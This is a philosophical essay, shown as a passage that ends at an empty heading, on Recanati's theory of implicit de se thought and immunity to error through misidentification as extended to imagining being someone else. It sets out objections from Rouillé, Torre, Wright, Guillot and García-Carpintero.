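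Recanati (2009), in *De re and de se*, calls thoughts of this kind implicitly de se. When a woman feels a pain, the content of her thought is something like "there is pain". The thought is about her because she can learn of a pain in this way only if it is hers. In an explicit de se thought, she represents herself as the one in pain.

To explain how she does so, Recanati uses the metaphor of a mental file, in which a person stores what she takes to be information about one object. Everyone has a file, EGO, for what they learn about themselves through bodily feeling and other ways of knowing that work only for oneself. Kaplan's example is a man who sees in a mirror that somebody's trousers are on fire, without realising they are his. He puts the information in his file for the man in the mirror and leaves EGO unchanged, so his thought is about himself only by accident. Wittgenstein's accident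 victim makes the opposite mistake. He puts "has a broken arm" into EGO because he believes the arm he sees is his.

Recanati leaves more out of the content of an experience than Higginbotham or Lewis does. Suppose a woman sees a man dancing frantically. On the view that Recanati attributes to Higginbotham and Searle, the content of her experience includes the man's dance, the subject of the experience and the perceptual relation between them. Lewis leaves out the subject but keeps the relation, so the content is the property of seeing the man dance. Recanati leaves out both, so the content is only the man's dancing.

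Recanati objects that the other two views require too much of the perceiver. A child can see a man dance like mad without having any concept of an experience, its subject or the relation between them. Capone raises much the same worry about Higginbotham.

According to Recanati, Lewis keeps the relation only because he thinks that every thought ascribes a property to its thinker at the time of thinking. On that view, a man who remembers a dance can ascribe to himself only the property of having seen it, not the dance itself. Recanati rejects this assumption. He holds that different modes can direct a content to different circumstances, and that memory directs it to the past. This leaves room for a mode that directs the content to a person other than the thinker, which Recanati needs for imagination.

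### What the argument guarantees

The argument would face a problem if surgeons cross-wired the man to his neighbour's legs. His experience still wouldn't represent him, but he would judge that his own legs were crossed when the crossed legs were his neighbour's. So the self's absence from the content of the experience doesn't by itself guarantee that he is right about whose legs are crossed. The guarantee also depends on the claim that people can feel only their own legs from the inside.

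Recanati discusses this case in *Le soi implicite*, along with one of "quasi-perception", in which a person's visual experiences show what is in front of somebody else. He agrees with Evans that the person in such a case has no weaker claim to fall back on and so has not misidentified anyone, but he says that his own theory does not depend on whether this is right.

Recanati thinks these cases reveal two kinds of self-awareness. A man who remembers a street is aware that he is the one remembering it and that he is the one who saw it. A surgeon might make him wrong about who saw the street by giving him another person's memory, but even Descartes's evil demon couldn't make him wrong about who is now remembering it. Recanati thinks both kinds of awareness are immune to error through misidentification, but that the immunity is stronger for the awareness of who is remembering. His argument from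 mode and content explains only the weaker immunity, and he leaves the stronger one for another occasion.

In the two 2009 papers, Recanati also rejects as too strong the suggestion in *Perspectival Thought* that only implicit de se thoughts are immune. A man counting how many people in a room have crossed legs may explicitly include himself because he feels that his own are crossed. This judgement is explicit but still immune, because it uses no identity premise, only the step that Recanati elsewhere calls Reflection.

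### Imagining without the imaginer

At first the argument seems to apply to Vendler's swimmer. When Vendler imagines the cold and the current, he doesn't represent the person who feels them, so the content includes nobody he could misidentify.

When the imaginer keeps his viewpoint on the cliff and pictures himself in the waves, he is involved twice, as the person watching and as the swimmer. Recanati says in *Perspectival Thought* that the imaginer here "plays two roles" (quoted in *Remembering From the Outside*). Like Vendler, Recanati treats picturing oneself from the outside as a special case of imagining from the inside.

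But in a footnote to *Le soi implicite*, Recanati gives two reasons for treating imagination as a special case. One is that it simulates other modes. Perceiving a scene requires being in front of it, and remembering a scene requires having perceived it. Imagining a scene requires no particular relation of its own. It borrows the relation from the mode it simulates, such as seeing when someone imagines seeing the sea, or feeling when someone imagines feeling cold.

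The other reason is that the imagined experience need not concern the imaginer. A woman can imagine what it is like for anyone to receive the Nobel Prize. She can also imagine being Napoleon at Waterloo, in which case Napoleon stands in front of the imagined troops. In both cases she imagines the experience from the inside.

So the second step of the argument fails for imagination. Someone who feels their legs through proprioception can only ascribe the sensations to themselves, but someone who imagines the same sensations can ascribe them to themselves, to Napoleon or to nobody in particular. Thoughts about the weather can vary in a similar way. Recanati grants that people sometimes think "It is raining" about a place other than the one they are in, for example during a telephone call. He attributes this to a difference in mode, with the content still being just rain.

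Recanati coined the term "quasi-de se" for imaginings like the one about Napoleon. Torre's *First-Person Imaginings* quotes the definition from Recanati's unpublished 2007 manuscript, "Imagining De Se". Such an imagining is first-personal in the same way as an implicit de se thought, since its content is a property and does not include whoever has it. But the imaginer "imaginatively ascribes" the property, in Torre's words, to the person whose point of view she has taken up. The content neither includes the imaginer nor concerns her.

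The term recalls Shoemaker's quasi-memory, a comparison Recanati himself makes. The imaginer sees the world through another person's eyes, as a quasi-rememberer "remembers" another person's past. The comparison is imperfect because, at least on the causal version of quasi-memory, there is a fact about whose past the memory comes from, and the quasi-rememberer can be wrong about it. By contrast, when a woman sets out to imagine being Napoleon, no causal history has to connect her images to him, and it is hard to see what fact could show that she had really been imagining being Wellington.

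Even Vendler's own example may not be about the person imagining. Recanati says in a 2016 text that someone asked to imagine swimming in that water may imagine only what it is like for the people already in it, or for anybody in their position. This fits D'Ambrosio and Stoljar's observation that "Imagine swimming in that water" can be followed by "One would be so cold". It also weakens the link between imagining something from the inside and thinking about oneself, whereas only surgery could break the corresponding link in bodily feeling.

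The woman who imagines being Napoleon still can't be wrong about who is imagining. She has the stronger immunity that Recanati attributes to awareness of one's own mental states. In perception and memory, the subject is also guaranteed to be the person who is or was in front of the scene. A quasi-de se imagining lacks this second guarantee, but the woman doesn't need it because she isn't ascribing the scene to herself.

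### Which identifications can go wrong

For imagination, it is wrong to summarize Recanati's view as saying that the implicit self is immune and that any explicit identification with somebody is open to error.

The identifications Recanati regards as open to error start from a figure the thinker has perceived or remembers. For example, a man might see someone in a mirror or a film and take that person for himself, or he might remember a film of someone clumsily climbing a wall and believe, then or later, that he was the climber. In each case, the figure was a particular person before the man formed an opinion about who it was, and his opinion may be false.

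A person can also misidentify himself by name. A man who feels that his legs are crossed might wrongly believe "I am Paul" and conclude that Paul's legs are crossed. As with the rain in Cajarc, the error comes from a name that his experience did not supply.

In another footnote to *Le soi implicite*, Recanati says that someone who imagines a scene from the outside cannot be wrong about who the figures in it are, because the imaginer can settle this by stipulation. If Vendler pictures a scrawny man in the waves and decides that the man is himself, he can't later discover that it was his neighbour. The footnote refers back to *Perspectival Thought* for this point, so the point predates 2009.

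By the same reasoning, a woman who stipulates that she is Napoleon within her imagining has not made a mistake about who she is. She could make that mistake by *believing* that she was Napoleon, like Heimson, the madman in Perry's example who believes he is David Hume. She could also see a stranger on a train, take him for a famous actor and imagine being him. The error would then be in her belief about who the stranger was.

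There are two different explanations of immunity here. When Vendler imagines the cold, he can't misidentify the swimmer because he doesn't represent one. When he pictures the man in the waves, he does represent a swimmer, but it is up to him who the swimmer is. The second explanation also differs from the one for the man who counts crossed legs, because that man's judgement is immune through being based on bodily feeling, while Vendler hasn't based "That swimmer is me" on anything.

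### Is the imaginer really absent?

Rouillé (2024), in *How Much of Your Self Do You Need to Imagine Being Someone Else?*, argues that Recanati removes too much of the self. He starts from the grammar of "Williams imagines being Napoleon", which seems to have the same structure as "Vendler imagines swimming in the ocean", with a silent subject that refers back to the imaginer. According to Rouillé, *Perspectival Thought* itself holds that sentences of this form can report only implicit de se thoughts. If the silent subject refers back to Williams, he must be somewhere in the imagining.

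Rouillé defends the view that the imagining is genuinely de se, and that to imagine being Napoleon is to pretend to be him, much as an actor plays a part. He takes the idea from the philosopher Kendall Walton, who says that Williams imagines having certain experiences himself in order to illustrate to himself what Napoleon experiences. This requires an "imaginee", a version of Williams within the imagining who plays Napoleon but is not one of the figures on the battlefield.

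Recanati recognises only Williams at his desk and Napoleon at Austerlitz. He cites Leibniz's remark that a man who wishes he were the King of China wants only to cease to exist and for there to be a king in China. According to Rouillé, Recanati considers this remark a devastating objection to the pretence view.

Rouillé's main argument uses one imagining inside another. Compare these two:

- Recanati imagines being Napoleon.
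- Recanati imagines being Williams imagining being Napoleon.

Recanati imagines the desolation at Austerlitz as Napoleon sees it both when he imagines being Napoleon and when he imagines being Williams imagining being Napoleon, but the two exercises differ. A Frenchman who imagines being Napoleon will probably have him think in French. If he imagines being Williams imagining being Napoleon, he may have Napoleon think in English, or in French with a British accent. Rouillé argues that Recanati's theory can't distinguish the two exercises because it allows only for the person imagining and the person whose experience he imagines, which leaves no place for Williams.

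Rouillé calls what Williams contributes his "cognitive make-up". He compares it with the protruding ears that Ian McKellen brings to the role of Richard III, although they have nothing to do with Shakespeare's plot. Kenneth Branagh could also play McKellen playing Richard III, and might then copy McKellen's pronunciation of a word. Likewise, a physicist who imagined being Einstein at the Nobel ceremony would include a lot of physics in Einstein's thoughts, but he would leave much of it out if he were imagining how Recanati would imagine being Einstein.

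The examples show that the exercises differ, but Recanati may be able to explain why. If Napoleon thinks in French in one imagining and in English in the other, their contents seem to differ. Rouillé rejects this reply, insisting that the relevant difference lies in the attitude and not in what the person imagines, but his own examples suggest otherwise. Recanati could also say that the nested imagining concerns Williams and that its content is the property of imagining being Napoleon. Williams would then have a place in it as the person whose point of view Recanati takes up. Rouillé doubts that a simulation of a simulation makes sense without an imaginee, and Recanati would have to explain how it does.

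Rouillé also argues that people can fail to imagine being someone. Thomas Nagel argued that human beings can't imagine what it is like to be a bat. If taking another's point of view only required stipulation, Rouillé says, Nagel could stipulate that he was the bat. Actors can forget their lines, and on the pretence view imaginers can fail for similar reasons.

But Recanati doesn't have to say that stipulation settles everything about an imagining. Nagel can decide which bat his imagining is about and still be unable to supply the content, because he has no idea how echolocation feels. He would then fail to imagine *what* the bat experiences, but he wouldn't be mistaken about *whose* experience he was trying to imagine.

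The two views are also closer than this suggests. Rouillé acknowledges that Recanati also uses pretence, and that for Recanati a quasi-de se thought stands to a de se thought as a pretended first-person perspective stands to a real one. Rouillé sets misidentification aside, but if, as he holds, the imaginee is always the imaginer, then the silent subject is genuinely de se even when a woman imagines being Napoleon, so any mistake about whom the imagining concerns would have to lie in the link between her and the part she is playing.

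### Torre's two ways of being in an imagining

Torre raises a different problem. He asks the reader to imagine skiing down a steep mountain, with the wind in her face and the bumps under her feet, and then to imagine herself skiing down it as a spectator at the side of the slope would see her. The first person can enter an imagining in two ways, as the person imagined and as the point of view. The reader is the skier in both exercises, but the point of view is the skier's in the first and the spectator's in the second.

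According to Torre, the manuscript "Imagining De Se" treats the first exercise as implicitly de se and the second as explicitly de se, because the second includes an identification ("Look at me go!"). He objects that this draws the line between implicit and explicit thoughts in the wrong place. Explicit thoughts are supposed to be open to misidentification, but someone who imagines from the outside that she is skiing down a mountain cannot be mistaken in taking the skier to be herself, any more than she could if she imagined it from the inside.

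Torre is right about the skier, but on this point Recanati agrees with him. The footnote about stipulation in *Le soi implicite* says the same of any imagined scene. What the objection does show is that Recanati can't use vulnerability to error to *define* explicit de se thought, as Rouillé reports that *Perspectival Thought* did. He can still define it by whether the content represents the thinker. This seems to be enough to distinguish Torre's two exercises, along with two others in which the reader imagines Angela Merkel:

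| What the reader imagines | What the content represents | Whose point of view it is |
|---|---|---|
| Skiing, from the inside | Skiing | Her own |
| Herself skiing, from the side of the slope | Herself skiing | A spectator's |
| Merkel skiing, from the side of the slope | Merkel skiing | A spectator's |
| Being Merkel and skiing | Skiing | Merkel's |

Ninan's example of a man who imagines being Brigitte Bardot and kissing himself is harder for Recanati's theory to accommodate. The theory has room for both people, since the point of view is Bardot's and the content has to represent the imaginer as the person she kisses. But if he thinks of the kissed man as "me", he presumably uses his EGO file, and someone who has taken up Bardot's point of view might be expected to use "me" for Bardot. Recanati would have to explain why the file still stands for the imaginer. Torre accepts Ninan's argument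 that Recanati's theory cannot handle such cases.

Torre also wonders at what point an imagining stops being about the imaginer. If he imagines being an excellent skier of a different gender with several Olympic gold medals, is he ascribing all this to himself or to someone else? Recanati could answer that this depends on whom the imaginer means, not on how many properties he changes. It may sometimes be unclear whom he means, but that is true of daydreams on any theory.

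A more serious objection is that, on Recanati's account, imagining being Merkel skiing and imagining being Greta Thunberg skiing have the same content, the property of skiing. Someone might reply that the first imagining also includes being Chancellor of Germany and the second being a Swedish climate activist. Torre thinks this is ad hoc, because people don't always imagine anything that would distinguish the two women. Recanati has a better reply, which is that the imaginings differ in whom they concern, just as two thoughts that it is raining can concern different towns.

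Torre therefore invents a case in which two imaginings concern the same person. Lindsey, an Olympic skier, wakes from a coma after an accident with no memory of who she is. She imagines skiing down a mountain. Then she watches a skier on television, not realising that it is a recording of herself, and imagines being that skier. Both imaginings have the property of skiing as their content, and both concern Lindsey. Yet she would report them differently, and the first might give her pleasure while the second made her jealous.

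Recanati could use mental files to distinguish the two imaginings. Lindsey has an EGO file and a separate file for the skier on television, and she uses a different one in each imagining. But if Lindsey thinks of the skier by means of a file, she seems to be representing the skier. The second imagining would then resemble "It is raining in Cajarc" more than "It is raining". Recanati could no longer argue that, because Lindsey doesn't represent anyone, she can't misidentify the person whose experience she is imagining. He would have to appeal to stipulation here too, although he introduced it to explain why people can't misidentify the figures they picture from the outside.

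If Recanati doesn't appeal to mental files and says that the imagining concerns Lindsey herself, he preserves the original explanation but can't distinguish her two imaginings. This seems to be the most damaging of Torre's objections, but it applies mainly to imagining being someone else. When Lindsey shuts her eyes and imagines skiing, she doesn't need an open file for the skier.

Torre proposes adding a second centre to Lewis's centred worlds. He represents an imagined situation as ⟨w, ⟨x, y⟩⟩, where w is a possible world, x is the person the imaginer takes herself to be in it, and y is the point of view. If she imagines herself skiing from the inside, x and y are the same person. If she imagines herself from the side of the slope, x is the skier and y is the place where a spectator might stand. If the man in Ninan's example imagines kissing himself as Bardot, x is the man and y is Bardot.

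He builds this on an earlier proposal of Ninan's, in which what a person imagines depends partly on what she believes, including who she believes she is. That proposal distinguishes Lindsey's two imaginings, because she believes that the skier on television is someone else. But it includes no point of view in the content of anything imagined from the outside, which makes it hard to apply when Lindsey pictures two skiers racing. She can imagine being the one on the left, who is winning, or the one on the right, who is losing. The race and her beliefs are the same in both cases, but in Torre's notation x is the left skier in one and the right skier in the other.

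Ninan replied that the imagined worlds themselves differ in which skier is Lindsey. Torre answered that this commits Ninan to the disputed metaphysical view that two worlds could be exactly alike in every quality and differ only in who is who. It also leaves unexplained how Lindsey's imagining that *she* is winning differs from her imagining that *Lindsey* is winning, when she doesn't know that she is Lindsey.

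Torre's notation shows more clearly than Recanati's theory who the imaginer takes herself to be, but it doesn't explain why she can't be wrong about this. Torre takes it as obvious that she can't. For imaginings from the outside, only Recanati offers an explanation, which is that the imaginer decides who is in the scene.

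## Recanati's revision and his critics (2012–2018)

In his 2012 chapter, Recanati withdrew the claim that only implicit de se thoughts are immune, which he had already called too strong in 2009, and developed a replacement. He thanks Daniel Morgan in a note for pressing him on the point.

Recanati kept the original theory's idea that the *experience* on which an immune "I" judgement rests must not represent the thinker, but he allowed the judgement itself to refer to her. This matters for imagining because "I am drowning", unlike the bare thought of drowning, explicitly refers to the person who drowns.

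### Immune judgements that mention the thinker

Recanati thinks people represent only what might have been otherwise. A man who wants to say that it is raining where he is, but not further down the valley, has a reason to think "It is raining here". If no other place is in question, "It is raining" is enough.

A thought can also include the thinker and still be immune to error through misidentification. A man with his eyes shut feels that his legs are crossed and thinks "My legs are crossed, unlike my neighbour's". He is comparing himself with his neighbour, so it is implausible that his thought leaves him out. But he knows about his own legs only by feeling them, so the thought is still immune.

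Recanati's other case is an inference:

- I am standing.
- I was born in Paris.
- So someone who was born in Paris is standing.

The man knows that he is standing because he can feel it. He knows where he was born less directly, perhaps from a birth certificate, which could turn out to be his cousin's. So "I am standing" is immune and "I was born in Paris" isn't. Yet the inference seems to work only because both premises ascribe something to the same person. If the content of "I am standing" were merely *standing*, as with "It is raining", it is hard to see what would connect it to the premise about Paris.

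A follower of Lewis could resist both examples. On Lewis's view, the man ascribes to himself the property of being cross-legged while his neighbour is not, and the inference is valid because anyone who is standing and was born in Paris lives in a world where someone born in Paris is standing. But this reply treats every belief as the self-ascription of a property. Recanati had already rejected that view, so given his own commitments he was right to revise his theory.

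### Reflection and the four-step chain

If an explicit thought can be immune, Recanati has to explain how the thinker becomes part of its content without an identity premise. He does so with a step he calls Reflection. Whenever the mode of an experience supplies something that the content leaves out, the thinker may include it in the content of a new thought without further evidence. Someone who sees rain and thinks "It is raining" may go on to think "It is raining here", provided she has the concept of *here*.

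Recanati holds that what a judgement concerns is part of what makes it the judgement it is, so someone who sees the rain doesn't have to work out which place her judgement is about. He therefore denies that her judgement relies on a hidden premise such as "What I see concerns the place where I am".

He sets out the first-person case as a chain of four thoughts:

1. Standing. (The man feels this, and the thought is implicitly de se.)
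2. I am standing. (He gets this by Reflection.)
3. I am François Recanati. (This is a further premise.)
4. François Recanati is standing. (This follows from lines 2 and 3.)

Any of these may be false, but only one of them can introduce a mistake about who is standing. Suppose the man is lying down and a balance disorder makes him feel upright. Then "Standing" and "I am standing" are both false, but he has not confused himself with anyone who is standing. Suppose instead that he is an amnesiac who has found Recanati's wallet in his coat. He is right that he is standing, but his false belief "I am François Recanati" leads him to conclude wrongly that Recanati is standing.

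"I am standing" is immune to error through misidentification because the man is justified in thinking it exactly when he is justified in the wordless thought it came from. Reflection therefore adds no new possibility of error. The same applies to the rain in Cajarc, with "here" in place of "I" and "Cajarc" in place of "Recanati".

Reflection always yields words like "I", "here" and "now", never a name. Recanati explains this by the relations on which experience depends. A man can feel a posture from the inside only if he *is* the person in that posture, and "I" refers to someone through that same relation. The name "François Recanati" refers to him independently of the relation, so the man needs a premise to connect the name with it.

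### The same chain for an imagined drowning

The 2012 chapter does not discuss imagining, so applying the chain to it goes beyond anything Recanati wrote there. A woman in an armchair imagines being Napoleon, and imagines drowning:

1. Drowning. (She imagines this from the inside.)
2. I am drowning.
3. I am Napoleon.
4. Napoleon is drowning.

If the man were really in the water and deluded about who he is, this would be Recanati's chain with different names. He would be right that he is drowning but wrong that he is Napoleon, and he would misidentify himself in concluding that Napoleon is drowning.

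The woman's case differs because she doesn't believe that anyone is drowning. Her imagining is not evidence of a drowning, so she has no justification that Reflection could pass on from "Drowning" to "I am drowning". At most, if "Drowning" is part of what she imagines, then so is "I am drowning".

It is also doubtful that Reflection can take her to "I am drowning". Reflection makes explicit only what the mode has supplied, and Recanati had conceded in 2009 that imagining, unlike bodily feeling, may concern someone else or nobody in particular. The mode does settle that she is the one imagining, so Reflection should safely give her "I am imagining drowning", much as the man at the mirror can safely think "I see crossed legs". To reach "I am drowning", the imagining must also be about her, or she must be speaking from the point of view she has taken up.

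If the "I" in "I am Napoleon" already expresses Napoleon's point of view, the woman settled the identity when she set out to imagine being him. Unlike the amnesiac's belief about the wallet, it could not turn out to be false. If "I" stands for the woman herself, the sentence means that she and Napoleon are one person, and Williams's old problem returns. But imagining an impossibility is not making a mistake. "I am Napoleon" can introduce misidentification only if she *believes* it, or if she relies on some other belief to settle whom she is imagining.

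So the chain supports part of Recanati's view. In the bare thought "Drowning" there is nobody for the woman to misidentify. But his reason for thinking the explicit "I am standing" is immune does not apply to an imagined "I am drowning", since the mode no longer determines whom the thought is about.

### Can the mode supply the wrong person?

Crispin Wright doubts that the mode can explain immunity even for real experiences. In *Reflections on François Recanati’s ‘Immunity to error through misidentification’*, he defends what he calls the Simple Account. It amounts to Evans's view that a judgement is immune if it rests on no identification, and Wright thinks this is nearly all there is to say.

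This makes immunity common and rather uninteresting. "You are standing very close" is also immune when it is based on looking. So is a conclusion about a number's prime factors, if the person calculating has thought of the number in only one way throughout. Wright compares admiring "I" judgements for their immunity with praising a judgement that involved no inference for being free of fallacies.

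On this account, the experience can also include what the judgement is about. When someone judges "You are looking lovely today", the person he is addressing is part of what he sees.

Wright cites Hume's remark that when Hume looked into himself, he found only perceptions and never the self that had them. Similarly, a man who watches two blue tits on a bird feeder sees the birds and not himself watching, yet his experience entitles him to say "I can see blue tits". Wright calls this the basic strength of Recanati's proposal, but he doubts that the details fit every case. It is unclear what the mode of a headache would be, and a pain may not represent anything, while the content of seeing the blue tits already seems complete.

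Wright's main objection uses an analogy with a text from which every name has been removed, leaving gaps followed by phrases like "is tall". The sentences are in different fonts, and a key lists the object that goes with each font. If the reader has good reason to trust the key, he can justifiably put only one name into each gap. But the key may be wrong, and then he will be wrong about which object is tall. Recanati has argued that a man who feels crossed legs is entitled to ascribe them only to himself. According to Wright, Recanati hasn't explained why the man's entitlement is any safer than the reader's.

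Wright then argues that the claim of immunity is no safer for bodily feeling than for memory, where he and Coliva also appeal to background presuppositions. A man who sees his Aunt Lillian a few feet away doesn't infer who she is, but he presupposes that the woman is not a twin he doesn't know about. Similarly, Wright says, "My legs are crossed" presupposes that the person whose limbs are causing these sensations is me. Cross-wired nerves could make that presupposition false without changing how anything feels. He therefore denies that judgements about felt posture are strictly immune, and counts them as counterexamples to Recanati's theory.

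Wright assumes that people can tell the mode of an experience from what it is like to have it. Recanati could deny this and reply that proprioception is by definition a way of getting information about one's own body, so the cross-wired man only seems to be using it, as someone hallucinating only seems to see. Recanati's 2012 chapter allows for this reply, since he says there that the mode secures the right relation only if all goes well. Wright anticipates the reply and objects that a mode the thinker can't recognise couldn't help him to know whose legs are crossed. That seems too strict, because people learn things by sight without being able to rule out hallucination.

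Still, if proprioception concerns one's own body by definition, it isn't surprising that it never presents the wrong body. The definition doesn't answer Wright's question, which was why a man with a certain feeling can't be wrong about whose legs he is feeling. Recanati does better to rely on Evans's point that the cross-wired man has no weaker claim to make instead, and on Morgan's objection that Wright's kind of test implies that every judgement rests on an identity.

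Wright's objection about bodily feeling doesn't carry over to imagining, because it depends on the sensations having a source in somebody's body, so that they can carry information about the wrong person. When a woman imagines drowning, the cold she imagines carries no information about the temperature of anybody's skin, so she isn't presupposing that she is the person whose body the cold comes from. Nothing determines whom the imagining is about until she decides, and she can't misidentify that person by deciding who it is.

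So the claim that she can't misidentify the drowner survives this objection, but it depends little on Recanati's account of the mode. The Simple Account explains it at least as easily. She relies on no grounds at all, and therefore on no identity premise.

Another of Wright's objections poses a bigger problem for the imagined "I am drowning". Recanati had extended his chain to smell. A man who smells a skunk first thinks "Skunk!" and then, by Reflection, "That, which I smell, is a skunk". On this analysis, he risks misidentification only when he adds that the thing he smells is the animal he sees.

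Wright objects that the move to "That, which I smell" needs support beyond the experience itself. A guide in a Ugandan jungle who hears a roar and says "That's a gorilla!" is drawing on what he knows about where such roars come from, which hearing alone could not have told him. Likewise, the smell of skunk might come from a joke-shop aerosol, so smell doesn't guarantee an animal. Reflection works only where the mode guarantees an object, and imagining doesn't guarantee a person.

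### How much of a subject the theory needs

On Recanati's theory, a content that leaves the thinker out is true or false relative to the person it concerns, called the "centre" in work on centred worlds. Guillot (2013), in *The limits of selflessness*, accepts that this may be a good way to describe thoughts about oneself, but denies that it explains why they are immune to error through misidentification.

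On Recanati's explanation, the thinker has no need to represent the centre because it never varies. But the centre stays constant only while people's nerves and sense organs are connected in the usual way, so Guillot concludes that the theory explains at most de facto immunity. She suggests that Recanati might extend it to the stronger immunity he had left unexplained, since no rewiring can change who is having an experience, and the thinker would therefore never need to represent the experiencer either.

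She doesn't think the extension succeeds, because it explains only why a mistake is missing. A stone makes no mistakes about whose experiences are whose. What needs explaining is how people come to know that their experiences are theirs. Following the philosopher Jérôme Dokic, Guillot separates two claims that the word "immunity" runs together:

- *Metaphysical immunity*: if I am aware of a property through experience, that instance of the property could not belong to anyone else.
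- *Epistemic immunity*: if I am aware of a property through experience, I could not fail to know that it is mine, should I consider the matter.

She thinks Recanati has explained a weak version of the metaphysical claim but not the epistemic one. He suggests that people know whom a thought concerns because they know its mode. But people sometimes can't tell whether a vivid scene in their mind is a memory, last night's dream or something they made up, even though they have no doubt about who is thinking of it. It would be odd if their knowledge of who is thinking depended on their less secure knowledge of the mode.

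Guillot's example is especially relevant to imagining, since people can forget that they imagined something. Suppose a girl hears that her brother nearly drowned and imagines it vividly from the inside. Thirty years later she takes the scene for a memory and says "I nearly drowned once". She is right that somebody nearly drowned but wrong about who. Recanati could say that she has mistaken one mode for another, and that nobody was misidentified *in the imagining*. That seems right, but it limits what he can claim, because any immunity the imagining has doesn't extend to a judgement that treats the imagining as evidence.

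Her deeper worry is about the centre itself, which Lewis took to be a point in space and time within a possible world. Guillot finds this too thin, because a point of view in that sense is only a location. A map can mark a scenic viewpoint even if no one is standing there looking. The theory needs a subject at the centre, someone who can be aware of herself as herself. But then it assumes what a theory of de se thought is supposed to explain. It also loses much of its economy, since it was meant to do without self-representation.

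Recanati had anticipated some of this in a 2007 paper. He wrote that a subject is an ordinary person who differs from other people only in the "contingent role he or she plays" with respect to a particular thought. As Guillot explains it, the subject is the person who produces the thought, is in a position to grasp it, and acts on it, as when I think "Bear attacking!" and run.

She replies with the example of an electric iron. Its thermostat detects the iron's own temperature, its power goes up or down accordingly, and a lamp shows when it is not hot enough yet. If a self-directed detector and a suitable reaction are enough for thoughts about oneself, the iron has such thoughts.

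Recanati would need a more demanding role. He can't require the ability to perform Reflection, because he wants a small child with no concept of a self to have implicit de se thoughts. He might require memory, or a wide range of actions under the control of many different states. Guillot grants that her argument doesn't rule this out, but points out that the explanation would then come from this richer account of minds. He could also say that he set out to explain why subjects don't misidentify themselves, which is a smaller task than explaining what a subject is. That seems a fair defence of the metaphysical claim, but it doesn't affect Guillot's conclusion about the epistemic one.

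The functional reply is harder to defend when someone imagines being another person. Napoleon didn't produce the woman's thought about drowning and won't act on it. If the centre is whoever produces the thought and acts on it, the woman herself is the centre of everything she imagines, and there is no quasi-de se imagining. Rouillé, who thinks the imaginer is always present, would accept this conclusion, but Recanati can't.

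He could say that Napoleon plays the role only within the imagining, as the person who *would* be having the experience. But then the woman has to imagine the experience as somebody's, so what she imagines again involves the rich notion of a subject.

The objection is weaker when she simply imagines herself drowning. She then both produces the thought and is the person it concerns, and Recanati can say that she represents herself in neither role. In the Napoleon case, Recanati needs to explain what makes the imagining concern Napoleon, and neither a point in space nor a causal role explains this.

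### An identifying concept without an identity premise

García-Carpintero thinks Recanati was wrong to explain immunity by the absence of a concept that identifies what a thought is about. He explains it instead by the absence of an identity premise, since a thought can include an identifying concept without resting on such a premise. He illustrates this with a case of Perry's, in which a shopper follows a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the person with the torn sack, who turns out to be himself. If the shopper recognises himself in a mirror and thinks "I am making a mess", he relies on the premise that he is the man in the mirror. If he looks down and sees the torn sack in his own trolley, he can think the same thing without any such premise, though his thought still includes the concept expressed by "I".

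So immunity needs only the absence of the premise, whereas Recanati had originally explained it by the absence of the concept. He concedes this in his 2012 revision but still derives every immune explicit thought from an implicit one. García-Carpintero finds that derivation hopeless for "This keyboard is black", said while looking at a keyboard. The thinker has picked out the keyboard from other things in view, and it is hard to see how the mode of seeing could have supplied that object.

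However, he agrees with Recanati, against Wright, that immunity needs a more substantial explanation. On the Simple Account, some judgements lack an identity premise, but the account doesn't explain why. It also has trouble with the case of a man who recognises his wife across the street. He doesn't infer who she is, but his judgement is open to misidentification because the woman could be her double. If the judgement counts as having no identity premise, the account wrongly makes it immune. If a background presupposition is enough to remove immunity, judgements of felt posture lose their immunity too, as Wright accepts.

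According to García-Carpintero, Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever go further and argue that there is no immunity to explain, because a science-fiction case can defeat any supposed example. They imagine a man wired to receive "introspective" awareness of how things seem to somebody else. García-Carpintero answers that this makes sense only if introspection is a purely causal process, which most philosophers deny. He wants to keep de facto immunity as a genuine kind of immunity and explain how it differs from the kind that holds in every circumstance.

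A third difficulty is that a judgement can be wrong about who did something without relying on an identity premise. For example, a man peels some oranges, separates the segments and goes out. When he comes back the segments have gone, and he concludes that someone has eaten them. Then he sees Mary holding a piece of peel and judges that she ate them. He hasn't identified Mary with a particular thief, since for all he knows several people ate them. But he may still be right that someone ate the oranges and wrong that Mary did.

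Wright handles such cases by adding that an immune judgement must not depend on combining separate pieces of information in this way. García-Carpintero thinks this only restates the difference.

García-Carpintero's own explanation uses presuppositions, such as the presupposition in "It was John who stole the camera" that someone stole it. A person who says "I am hungry" asserts something about a particular individual, which is true if that individual is hungry. She also presupposes that this individual is the one uttering that very "I". This presupposition determines whom her assertion is about but is not part of what she asserts. He says the same of thoughts, with a use of the self-concept in place of the spoken word.

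The model for immunity is Evans's invented name "Julius", which refers by stipulation to whoever invented the zip. It therefore can't turn out that someone invented the zip but Julius didn't. García-Carpintero thinks that evidence can play a similar part for "I". If a woman feels toothpaste on her forehead, the feeling helps to fix whom her "I" refers to, since her body is the one she normally feels. If she sees toothpaste on a forehead in a mirror, what she sees doesn't help to fix the reference, and the forehead may be someone else's. This explains why the same sentence can be immune on one basis and not on another. The judgement based on feeling is immune only de facto, because in a world of cross-wired nerves she would no longer be entitled to presuppose that the body she feels is her own.

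John Campbell had objected that accounts of this type create a problem where none existed. If "I" means whoever hears these trumpets in one thought and whoever has this headache in another, how does anyone know that the same person hears the trumpets and has the headache? García-Carpintero replies that people need no further premise to conclude this, just as they need none to conclude from "Pavarotti recorded *Othello*" and "Pavarotti sang yesterday" that somebody did both. He explains this using mental files. Recanati's EGO file plays much the same role, so their views on this point are closer than the rest of the dispute suggests.

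According to García-Carpintero, Recanati replies that his own view is compatible with the Simple Account. On Recanati's view, immune judgements lack an identity premise because the self is absent from the experience. García-Carpintero prefers an explanation that covers judgements about keyboards as well as about oneself. That preference isn't decisive, because judgements may lack an identity premise for different reasons, as Wright points out. Recanati could therefore limit his explanation to "I"-judgements. He would lose the generality he sought in 2012, but his view of imagining doesn't need it.

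In a note, García-Carpintero mentions that the presuppositions attached to names in fiction are merely pretend. He doesn't apply this to imagining being someone else, but it could be extended to that case. The woman who imagines being Napoleon would pretend that her "I" picks out Napoleon and that he feels the cold water. Within that pretence, it couldn't turn out that someone feels the water but "I" picks out someone else.

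This would explain why an imagined "I am drowning" is immune even though the thought contains a concept of the drowner, which Reflection could not explain. The explanation needs more work, since his account concerns judgements that people have grounds for, and pretending is not judging. But if it is right, the drowner can't be misidentified even when the self is explicit in the imagining, and this claim doesn't depend on Recanati's reason for it.

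### What exactly the error is

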